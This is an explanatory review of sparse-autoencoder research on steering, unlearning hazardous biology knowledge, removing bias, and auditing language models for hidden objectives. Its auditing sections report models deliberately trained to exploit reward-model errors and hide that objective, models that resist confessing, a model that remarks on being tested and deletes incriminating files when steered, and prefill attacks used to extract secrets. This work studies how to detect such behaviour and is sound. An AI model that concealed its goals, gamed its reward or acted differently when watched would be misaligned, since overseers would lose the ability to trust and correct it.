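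Jørgensen and Hansen object that comparing steering with prompting is unfair, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. But a shop that wants its chatbot to mention refunds should still write a prompt. The two accept this, calling steering "controlled damage" that is less useful in production than in research. The case for steering is stronger when neither a prompt nor more training data is likely to solve the problem.

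### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from suspecting a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes such a case. Before releasing the model, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting files that would incriminate it. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it remarked that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use. Google DeepMind points out that the usual remedy, more realistic test data, is very hard to produce for this problem.

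Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress the model's awareness of being tested by subtracting directions from its activations. Ten directions were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the second described it as an AI having a conversation. The steering vector is the activation at the end of the first prompt minus the activation at the end of the second, which is difference in means with one example on each side.

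Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Some also made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of the scenarios, although most had rates of 1–5% or zero. Ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misbehaviour, so the strength of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect.

Google DeepMind reports the increase as from 0% to roughly 8%, matching the system card. It attributes the best result to a vector from a single pair of prompts and concludes that SAEs "did not beat steering" with simple vectors. The team finds this telling because researchers had put so much work into SAEs, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts.

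However, the experiment compares the two methods only roughly. Anthropic scaled all the SAE features to the same length but left the prompt vectors at different lengths, and chose the strengths by trial and error. With only 100 scenarios, the difference between causing misbehaviour in 5% and in 8% could easily be chance. In a second experiment, an AI auditor held longer conversations with the model. One of the two directions that Anthropic singles out for increasing several kinds of worrying behaviour in these conversations was an SAE feature. The evidence supports a tie better than a clear win for the prompt vectors, but even a tie favours prompt vectors because making one takes only two sentences.

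The 8% is also not the model's true rate of misbehaviour. In one scenario, the steered model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should, and Anthropic notes that steering may have damaged its reasoning. Results varied between tests. On a set of scenarios about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero whichever direction the researchers subtracted. In the original 100 scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 steered with the most effective direction still misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, did without steering (about 11%).

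The SAE was more useful earlier, for finding features. Anthropic had compared the model's activations early and late in its final phase of training, and features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activations had grown most on the misbehaviour tests. Four of the ten SAE features came from this comparison, including "Fake or suspicious content", the one that stood out in the longer conversations. Anthropic's researchers had written that label themselves to replace a machine-written one.

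## Can SAE features remove knowledge or bias without damaging the rest of the model?

SAE features can remove a topic or an unwanted cue with little measured damage to the rest of the model. But for hazardous knowledge, several of the best results come from using the features to detect the topic. A simpler classifier might detect it just as well, and the main comparisons in these studies don't include one.

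Deleting a concept is a stricter test than steering of the claim that a feature stands for one concept, because deletion avoids other damage only if the chosen features contain the whole concept and nothing else. Suppose an SAE has spread the concept of refunds over five features. Turning up one of them might still make a chatbot talk about refunds, but switching one off would leave the other four carrying the concept. If that feature also carries information about train tickets, switching it off would damage what the model knows about trains.

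### Measuring what the model loses and keeps

Evaluating unlearning requires two scores, one for the topic to be removed and one for everything else. Most of these studies use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and MMLU, a general exam in subjects such as history and geography. Both have four options per question, so a model that has lost all knowledge of a topic should still get about 25% right by chance.

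Stronger interventions usually remove more of what they target but also do more damage to the rest of the model. In this invented example, the model originally answered 100 hazardous and 100 harmless questions correctly. The table shows how many it still gets right after each intervention.

| Strength | SAE, hazardous | SAE, harmless | Fine-tuning, hazardous | Fine-tuning, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
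| Light | 80 | 99 | 60 | 99 |
| Medium | 50 | 95 | 45 | 95 |
| Heavy | 27 | 85 | 35 | 85 |

Plotting the three points for each method gives its trade-off curve. A developer who can accept losing only one harmless answer should choose fine-tuning, which leaves 60 hazardous answers instead of 80, but one who can accept losing 15 should choose the SAE. A paper that reports only one point per method could make either method look better.

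### Why zero was not enough

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, ran an early test on two small Google chat models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. For each model, they kept only the WMDP biology questions that it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for Gemma 2B.

To choose features for Gemma 2 2B, they ran the SAE on text related to bioweapons and on Wikipedia articles. They dropped features that fired on more than a small share (such as 1%) of the Wikipedia tokens, and ranked the rest by how often they fired on the bioweapons text. This didn't require any labels.

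A case study on Gemma 2B altered a feature for evolution and natural selection while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Without the change, the model gave the right answer with over 99% confidence, and setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference. Forcing the feature to between −10 and −15 began to change the answer. By about −20, the model was over 99% confident in a wrong answer, while its accuracy on unrelated questions hadn't changed.

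This is some evidence against the idea that the feature contains the knowledge, because removing the feature should then have been enough. At −20, the intervention adds the opposite of the feature at about twice its highest normal strength, which is closer to steering than to deletion.

Farrell and colleagues then clamped 10 to 50 features at once in Gemma 2 2B and compared the results with RMU, a standard unlearning method. RMU fine-tunes a few layers so that hazardous text produces misleading activations and ordinary text produces the usual ones. Both methods could remove a similar amount of knowledge. The SAE caused more errors than RMU on unrelated exam questions, but did less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary web text. They concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening would need a large change. Google DeepMind weighed this result, along with other poor results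 for SAEs, when it cut back its own SAE research.

The baseline, RMU, may have partly damaged Gemma 2B's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. After RMU, the model chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%. The questions are also imperfect, because for 39 of the 172, Gemma 2B picked the right option in every answer order even when the prompt left out the question.

The researchers also tested whether the features' directions mattered by pushing the activations along a random feature's direction whenever a chosen feature fired. This removed much less knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, but worked just as well in Gemma 2B. In the older model, the features may have been useful mainly for detecting hazardous text, and almost any large disturbance may then have been enough to remove the knowledge.

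### SAEBench's unlearning test

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned Farrell's experiment into an automatic test for any SAE. The test tries 16 settings, combining two cut-offs for how often a feature may fire on Wikipedia text, two numbers of features (10 and 20) and four negative strengths. It discards any setting that leaves the model with less than 99% of its original score on unrelated questions, then picks the remaining setting with the lowest accuracy on hazardous biology. This takes about ten minutes per SAE on one graphics card, after half an hour of preparation.

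Papers that propose new SAE designs, such as *AbsTopK* (2025), report one minus that accuracy. An SAE that removes nothing scores 0, and one that reduces the model to guessing scores about 0.75. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists SAEs with unlearning scores of 0.006 to 0.090, although their label scores were 0.83 to 0.88. The best of these SAEs removed only 9% of the hazardous answers while staying within the 1% limit on damage.

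The unlearning score depends heavily on the layer, and SAEs for the deepest layers that Karvonen and Rager's team tested scored close to zero. The team designed the benchmark mainly to compare SAEs with each other, and they acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks.

### Checking the topic before intervening

Farrell's method intervenes wherever a chosen feature fires, even in harmless text. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato et al., 2025) added a check on the whole prompt. Its method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, calculates the share of tokens on which at least one chosen feature fires. If that share is higher than in 95% of ordinary texts, the method sets the chosen features to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise, the model runs unchanged.

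They tested it on Gemma 2 2B and reported each method's best setting that kept at least 99% of the unrelated answers:

| Method | Hazardous biology | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% |
| Farrell's clamping | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

The guardrails, which check the topic of the whole prompt before clamping features, brought the model close to guessing on questions about hazardous knowledge. The check was essential, because clamping without it also removed this knowledge at high strengths but caused more errors on unrelated questions. However, none of the six baselines in the main comparison includes such a check. A fairer baseline would be a linear probe that decides when to intervene, combined with a fixed refusal.

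The unrelated questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so a guardrail that blocked nearly all biology could still have scored highly. Muhamed and colleagues also ran a harder test on a model trained on the Harry Potter books. Their method cut the model's score for knowledge of the books from 33.9 to 1.8, while the model's score on material from a fan encyclopedia rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. This is better evidence that the method can separate closely related material.

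In one experiment, Muhamed and colleagues chose features by their automatic labels alone. They searched Neuronpedia for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and took the 20 most relevant features for each, using no examples of hazardous text. This approach still beat RMU and Farrell's method, which is direct evidence that machine-written labels can be useful for this task. But they tried several thresholds and reported the best result. Also, a feature for biology in general is much broader than one for bioweapons.

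### Writing the change into the weights

Guardrails leave the knowledge in the model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can remove the guardrails. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the model instead. It automatically selects features that fire more on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field, then trains the model to suppress those features on the hazardous text while keeping its activations on harmless text close to the original.

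Their baselines were RMU and ELM, another fine-tuning method, and they tried 200 combinations of settings for each of the three. They also measured accuracy on school and college biology, the neighbouring knowledge that Muhamed's exam questions left out. These are the results for biology, with ELM omitted because it did worse overall than RMU:

| Model and method | Hazardous biology | Harmless biology | All of MMLU |
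|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% |

This is the strongest case for SAEs in unlearning, because the baselines got an equal search and the test included related knowledge. The advantage was smaller in cybersecurity, where CRISP and RMU had similar trade-off curves on both models. Of the three methods, CRISP still had the best combined score, which also counts how fluently the model writes about the topic. But on Gemma 2 2B, the original model scored 52.6 in cybersecurity and CRISP scored 49.0, so the combined score can rank an unmodified model above one that has had knowledge removed.

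Some of CRISP's advantage in fluency may not come from the SAE, because CRISP also trains the model to stay coherent on 20 sentences about the topic. Applying the same training to ordinary neurons or random directions would show how much the SAE adds, but the main comparison doesn't include this. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) also points out that a model's answers can't show whether unlearning has deleted the knowledge or only suppressed it.

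Someone choosing features by label would probably have missed two that CRISP selected in Gemma. Their labels related to flowers and financial crises, but Ashuach and colleagues found that the "flower" feature also fired on text about viral replication, and the "financial crisis" feature on text about poisoning and terrorism.

### Are the features only detecting the topic?

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, found that SAE features in image generators worked better for detecting concepts than for removing them, much like AxBench's gap between detection and steering. They tested four SAE methods, including one that Cassano had helped develop. The features reliably showed which parts of an image contained a horse, for example, but steering strongly enough to remove the horse caused severe visual flaws.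 The team got cleaner images by using the features only to locate the horse, then replacing the activations there with others from the same image.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, also use the features purely for detection in their method, ARIA. A linear classifier reads the SAE features as the model writes, and if it detects the forbidden topic, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know." They prove that, if this replacement never leaks anything:

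$$\text{average leakage} \le \varepsilon_f L_{\max}, \qquad \text{average damage} \le \varepsilon_r U_{\max}$$

Here *ε_f* is the share of hazardous cases that the detector misses, and *ε_r* is the share of harmless cases in which it intervenes. *L*max and *U*max are the worst possible leakage and damage in a single case. If both are 1, a detector that misses 3% of hazardous cases and intervenes in 1% of harmless ones has an average leakage of at most 0.03 and average damage of at most 0.01.

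ARIA beat four fine-tuning methods, including RMU, on two small models. But the proof would hold for any detector, and linear probes on raw activations usually detect concepts at least as well as SAE features do. Li and colleagues didn't compare ARIA with such a probe, so their result is stronger evidence for blocking answers by topic than for using an SAE to do it.

No independent group seems to have compared Dynamic SAE Guardrails, CRISP and the latest fine-tuning methods under equal conditions. *SAUL* (2026) shows how such a comparison could work. It tunes four fine-tuning methods until each lowers the model's accuracy on hazardous questions to about 25%, then compares their MMLU scores. Three scored between 53.5% and 54.2%, and the fourth, designed to resist relearning, scored 41.4%.

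Methods should be compared under the same set-up because small changes can alter their ranking. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two versions of an SAE-guided method in language models that don't write strictly from left to right. The version that removed more cybersecurity knowledge in one experiment removed less in another. One version also gave empty answers to 50 of 150 prompts in one trial and to none of 32 in another.

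### Removing a gender cue by hand

Deleting features has worked better for removing a misleading cue from a classifier. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested SHIFT on a classifier that read the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained the classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could use gender to predict profession. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

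The researchers found 67 features that affected the classifier's decisions. For each one, they read the texts that activated it and looked at the words whose probability it changed most. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to the person's profession and set them to zero.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Matches gender | Profession correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
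| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about 50% of the time. Unlike in Farrell's case study, setting features to zero was enough, perhaps because the researchers deleted most of the features that the classifier relied on. Their judgement was also good, since choosing 55 features with the help of gender labels gave the same 88.5% accuracy on profession as their own selection.

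The main baseline was the concept bottleneck, which classifies a biography by how closely its activations match a list of concepts. Deleting the gendered words would have been a harder baseline to beat, since Marks later found it to be competitive. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reran the experiment and took much less time to find features that worked about as well as SHIFT's, but its baselines don't include deleting the words either.

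SAEBench has an automatic version of SHIFT, which measures how much of the possible improvement the deletion achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Each *A* is an accuracy at predicting profession. For SHIFT without retraining, *S* would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. The SAEs listed in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* scored between 0.26 and 0.46 with 20 features deleted, though the tasks and models aren't the same. The automatic version also replaces the human judge with a probe trained to predict gender, so it needs the gender labels that SHIFT was designed to do without. It tests how well the SAE separates the two concepts, but not whether anyone can tell from reading about a feature that it should be removed.

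### Stopping a model from writing regular expressions

Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Sieve*, used SAE features to stop a model from writing regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) in its code, and report that this beat their baselines. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks attributes the success partly to a lack of good training examples for a probe, and partly to the SAE features having fewer side effects when used for steering. The lack of examples surprised him, and he guessed that someone skilled at generating artificial ones could have made a good enough set.

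Pai says that repeating the instruction to avoid regular expressions just before the model wrote its code didn't make it comply more often. Commenters suggested discarding any line that contained a regular expression, which a program can easily detect, and having the model write the line again. Pai considered a similar proposal a reasonable baseline but expected the rewriting to be expensive, and the team hadn't tested it.

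## Do interpretability tools help an auditor find a hidden objective?

Interpretability tools have helped auditors find a hidden objective, but most of the evidence comes from one model deliberately trained to have one, and searching its training data often worked about as well. Auditing is still the task closest to what interpretability is for, because an auditor has a model that may be behaving oddly and has to find out why. To classify emails, steer a chatbot or remove a topic, the user must already know the concept, and can usually collect examples of it or write a prompt about it.

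Observing a model's behaviour may not be enough to reveal its objective, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, give the example of a corporate spy who does the job well while secretly trying to gain power. The researchers built a model organism, a model with a deliberately planted flaw, so that they would know the right answer. They ran an auditing game, in which investigators who don't know the flaw try to identify it.

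### Training a model to please its grader

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores each answer by imitating human judgements. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot could learn to pursue high scores even when it has enough information to tell that doing so would leave users worse off. Marks and colleagues planted this objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. A language model then wrote fake blog posts, company memos and paper abstracts that presented these mistakes as the findings of an Oxford study. Training Haiku on these documents taught it about the mistakes but didn't teach it to exploit them. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52, using example answers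 and then reinforcement learning.

They held back the other five to check whether the model had learned a general objective or only 47 separate habits. It began to exploit those five as well, although the second stage contained no examples of them. It also exploited new mistakes that it had read about only in news articles in the prompt, and did so more often than when the articles attributed the same preferences to other groups, such as mathematicians.

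At first, the model sometimes admitted what it was doing. The researchers therefore included a severe penalty for such admissions as one of the 52 supposed mistakes, and trained the model to resist prompts designed to extract its objective.

### Four teams investigate

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. After an open-ended phase, each team had to explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, which was one of the five held-back behaviours. To win, a team had to trace this habit to the supposed reward-model mistakes and list more than 90% of them.

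Three teams received the model's weights and its training data, including 4.5 million sequences of general text. About 450 of these sequences, or one in 10,000, came from the fake documents. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send messages to the model. The table shows how long each team worked before discovering that the model knew about the supposed mistakes. "Hours" is the time when at least one member was working.

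| Team | Access | Route to the objective | Hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | SAE features and questioning | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | Questioning and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Did not find it | 14+ | 70+ |

Team 1's researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which SAE features were active on the final full stop. After examining almost 200 features, the researcher found one related to mistakes in reward models. The training texts that activated it most strongly included the fake documents, which revealed the objective.

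Team 2 first chatted with the model and listed its odd habits. The team then found a feature that fired when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film, and looked at similar features. Finally, the team put a list of the habits into a prompt. The eighth most active feature on that prompt was about reward-model mistakes.

Team 3 used a prefill attack, which means writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue. Its text imitated a private note about what the model should remember not to mention. Among hundreds of continuations, some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for in the data. (The team actually reached the documents slightly earlier by searching for an invented person's name, which appeared repeatedly because the language model that wrote them kept reusing it.)

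Team 1 needed 1.5 hours with SAEs and Team 3 needed six without them, but this is weak evidence that SAEs save time. The organisers had planned only one team with SAEs, and they split it in two after one member found the answer before most of the others, in California, had woken up. Team 1's time is therefore that of the fastest person in a larger group, chosen after the result was known. Team 2, the rest of that group, took longer than Team 3.

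Access to the training data probably mattered more. Team 3 had the weights but in practice only questioned the model, as Team 4 did. The main difference in their access was that Team 3 could search the data. But the teams also differed in size and experience, and four teams are too few to separate these effects.

### Could a text search have found it?

After the game, Marks and colleagues tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. When they searched with the sentence that Team 1 had given the model, a fake document ranked 20th. The search used a small open model with no access to Haiku's activations.

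This weakens the case for the SAE. The auditor could have got the same result with a tool that needs far fewer resources, and the feature may have fired simply because the sentence was about AI behaviour, in which case it didn't reveal anything the model was hiding.

However, the SAE worked in some cases where semantic search usually failed. If the query was an example of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with unwanted chocolate, the search rarely returned a fake document, because the recipe didn't mention AI. Features for reward-model mistakes could still be active on such examples. The researchers also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in 100 ordinary conversations. Of the SAE's million features, 83 were active on this marker more than 90% of the time, and two of those were about reward-model mistakes. An auditor could read through 83 features fairly quickly.

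These later experiments are weaker evidence than the game, because the researchers already knew the answer. They thought of checking the marker only after noticing a relevant feature there. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can help with audits in principle, but that more blinded experiments are needed to show whether it does in practice.

Ordinary questioning could also have achieved more than Team 4's failure suggests. The researchers gave the model unfinished text about an assistant, outside the usual chat format. One example described the assistant's strange behaviour and ended just before naming the root cause. Across five such prompts, 57 of 500 completions revealed important information about the supposed mistakes. The model had learned not to reveal this information when answering as the assistant, but this didn't fully carry over to other kinds of text. The information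 also appeared in 12 of 500 completions of an empty prompt, so this secret may have been unusually easy to extract.

### Replacing the teams with agents

People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. There are also few experts to recruit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, replaced the human teams with investigator agents that could repeat the game from the same starting point. An agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools.

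A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. Agents often stuck to an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. According to Boyer's (2025) reading-group handout on the study, the combining agent started with ten randomly chosen reports. If each had a 13% chance of containing the right answer, at least one would contain it about 75% of the time. The combining agent probably often had the right explanation but failed to identify it as correct.

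The 13% and 42% results both come from agents that had interpretability tools, so neither measures how much the tools help. Boyer reports a 44% success rate with the best combination of tools, and says that agents seemed to need either semantic search or an interpretability tool to succeed. So interpretability clearly helps an agent that can otherwise only chat, but it is less clear how much it adds for an agent that can already search the data by meaning.

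Boyer notes that the agents also did far worse when the SAE was trained on the chat training data as well as the general text. Marks and colleagues had similarly found that adding chat data when training their own SAEs made the relevant features worse, even though general text still made up 96.6% of the total. This may be why the 13% under realistic conditions is so far below 44%, since a developer auditing a real model would probably want tools that cover all of its training.

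An SAE trained without the fake documents didn't work at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this suggests the earlier SAEs may have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data. That would be a serious weakness in practice, because the data behind a real model's motive might be very rare or might not contain any direct statement of the motive.

A successful audit report can still contain bad findings. One report that Anthropic published correctly names the fictional Oxford study, but claims that the fabricated content extends across "virtually all areas of human knowledge", with examples from beekeeping to coin collecting. The fake documents had varied settings, such as a blog about fusion cooking, but were all about mistakes in reward models. Accepting the whole report because it identified the right study would mean accepting the exaggeration too.

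### Training one model to describe and another to rebuild

The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, offers a way to look for a motive without the training data. Both of its language models start as copies of the model under investigation. The verbaliser *V* receives an activation *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes the description *z*, and the reconstructor *R* tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both to reduce the average squared error:

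$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert_2^2\right], \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

The second part means that the verbaliser samples its description at random from the texts it might write about *h*.

The reconstructor is straightforward to train because the right answer is the original activation. The verbaliser has no correct description to copy, so it learns by trial and error. Suppose an activation comes from an email about a refund, and the verbaliser writes two descriptions of it. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation with an error of 0.3 from "a customer complaining about a purchase" and an error of 0.6 from "a message about train travel". Reinforcement learning then makes descriptions like the first more likely.

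The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2\right]}$$

Here *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two models could develop a code that people can't understand. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that helped keep the descriptions readable. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the score fell only slightly, so the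 reconstructor seems to rely mostly on their meaning.

### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on the same version of Haiku. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator agent because it didn't know about the original auditing game. A run succeeded if the agent's report established that the model knew its odd habits matched documented mistakes in reward models.

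In the main comparison, no agent could search the training data, and the researchers trained both the autoencoder and an SAE on general text without the fake documents. Anthropic reports that agents with the autoencoder found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs, while agents without it, including some with the SAE, did so in less than 3%. The autoencoder therefore raised the success rate by at least 9 percentage points, but even the best agents failed in most runs.

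In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the autoencoder on the response, and found feature descriptions that connected the behaviour to known reward-model biases. The autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that linked them. Its advantage was limited to helping agents connect habits to these biases, and it didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

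The result changed when agents could search the training data:

| Data the agent could search | Effect of the autoencoder | Effect of the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Raised the success rate | No reliable gain |
| General text with the fake documents | No gain over search alone | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Raised the success rate | No reliable gain |

Search worked better with only the general text than with all the data. When the agent had all the data, it mostly looked in the later chat training data, where it expected the problem to be. With only the general text, it often searched for "reward model" and found the fake documents almost immediately. Part of the autoencoder's benefit with all the data may therefore come from correcting a poor search strategy, and adding a sentence to the agent's instructions might have corrected it too.

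The success rates aren't directly comparable with those from July 2025, because the agents used a different model and different software. The researchers also changed the grading instructions, which had given too little credit to evidence from inside the model. They checked the new version against their own grades for 22 reports before using it unchanged for all runs. The correction was reasonable, but it favours tools that provide evidence from inside the model.

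They also knew which layer to examine. They trained the autoencoder just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model mistakes. The output of autoencoders for a layer about two thirds of the way through often described individual habits but never mentioned reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and might have to train several autoencoders. After the initial training on summaries, training one for the open model Gemma 3 27B took another day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 high-end graphics cards.

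It is also unclear how much of the answer came from the activations. The verbaliser started as a copy of the secretive model, so its weights contained what the fake documents had taught. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as the training drawing out this knowledge. Marks and colleagues had found that the model revealed its secret more readily when it wasn't answering as the assistant, so a copy trained to write descriptions might do the same. Giving the verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku would help to separate the two sources. If it still mentioned reward-model mistakes, it would be drawing on its own weights. The description would still be a useful clue for the auditor, but weaker evidence about what a particular activation contains.

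By Miller's formula, distinguishing a 3% success rate from a 13% one takes about 110 runs with the tool and 110 without. Repeating the game can provide that many runs, but they would all use one model with one planted motive. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and says it interprets the results cautiously.

### A good reconstruction can contain false statements

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check the descriptions' claims about the input text. Many were false, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. For a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder correctly identified the subject but named a source the passage didn't mention.

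A false detail can survive because it is close enough to the truth to help the reconstructor. When the researchers deleted individual claims, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the subject did more damage than removing unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true, so the researchers advise looking for recurring themes. They also try to confirm findings with another method before relying on them. Anyone can check an invented quotation against the input text, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check, and the verbaliser could infer a plausible motive that the activation doesn't contain.

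The audit tests whether the descriptions lead an agent to the right motive. An agent can succeed with descriptions that include invented details, as long as it follows the right theme. An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well without helping the agent, for example if it reads a layer where the motive doesn't appear. In the auditing game, the organisers could reject a wrong explanation because they had planted the objective themselves. For behaviours that nobody planted, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* reports no uplift from natural language autoencoders or other tools that read activations.

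## Does the help survive harder targets and stronger baselines?

Most of the help from interpretability tools disappears when the hidden behaviour is harder to find, or when the auditor has a better way of questioning the model. The secretive version of Haiku was one model with one motive, so a tool's success on it may have depended on how Marks and colleagues trained that model. Studies from 2026 use dozens or hundreds of models with known behaviours, and they compare interpretability tools with other baselines besides plain chat.

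### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional chatbot with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and criticising AI regulation whenever a specific law comes up.

Some models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents about researchers who had observed it in tests. Many then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the team also trained them not to. In the milder version, a model learned to imitate replies from which another model had removed the confession. The stronger version, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination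 of planting method and training against confession, for 56 in all.

The investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and had at most one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if a judge model accepted any of them. The team ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. These are some of the average success rates:

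| What the agent had | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box: text completion outside the chat format, prefilling, and having the model write a message as if it were the user. The first two had already drawn information out of the secretive Haiku. All three helped only when a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent read all the results. None of them beat plain chat when the agent had to write its own prompts.

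The team also tested five white-box tools: SAE features, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to activations from an earlier layer and lists the resulting words. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. As a group, the white-box tools helped only on the easiest targets, the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. There they raised success from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%, or about 51% without honesty steering. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same mild training, the difference was less than 1 point. On the KTO models, the white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone.

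The losses on the KTO models could be chance. Each type has only 14 models, so there were 224 runs per tool, and treating those runs as independent gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. The best black-box tools lead by far too much for chance to explain. Text completion with generated prompts reached 86.6% on the easiest targets and still reached 82.6% on KTO models trained on documents. But on KTO models trained on conversations, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points, so black-box tools helped little there too.

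The comparison didn't hold resources equal. The 25,000-token limit excluded tool output, and a single call to a black-box tool could send the model 100 new prompts. The SAE tool always returned features for the same 50 prompts, whatever the agent suspected. An agent that could choose the prompts might have learned more from the SAE.

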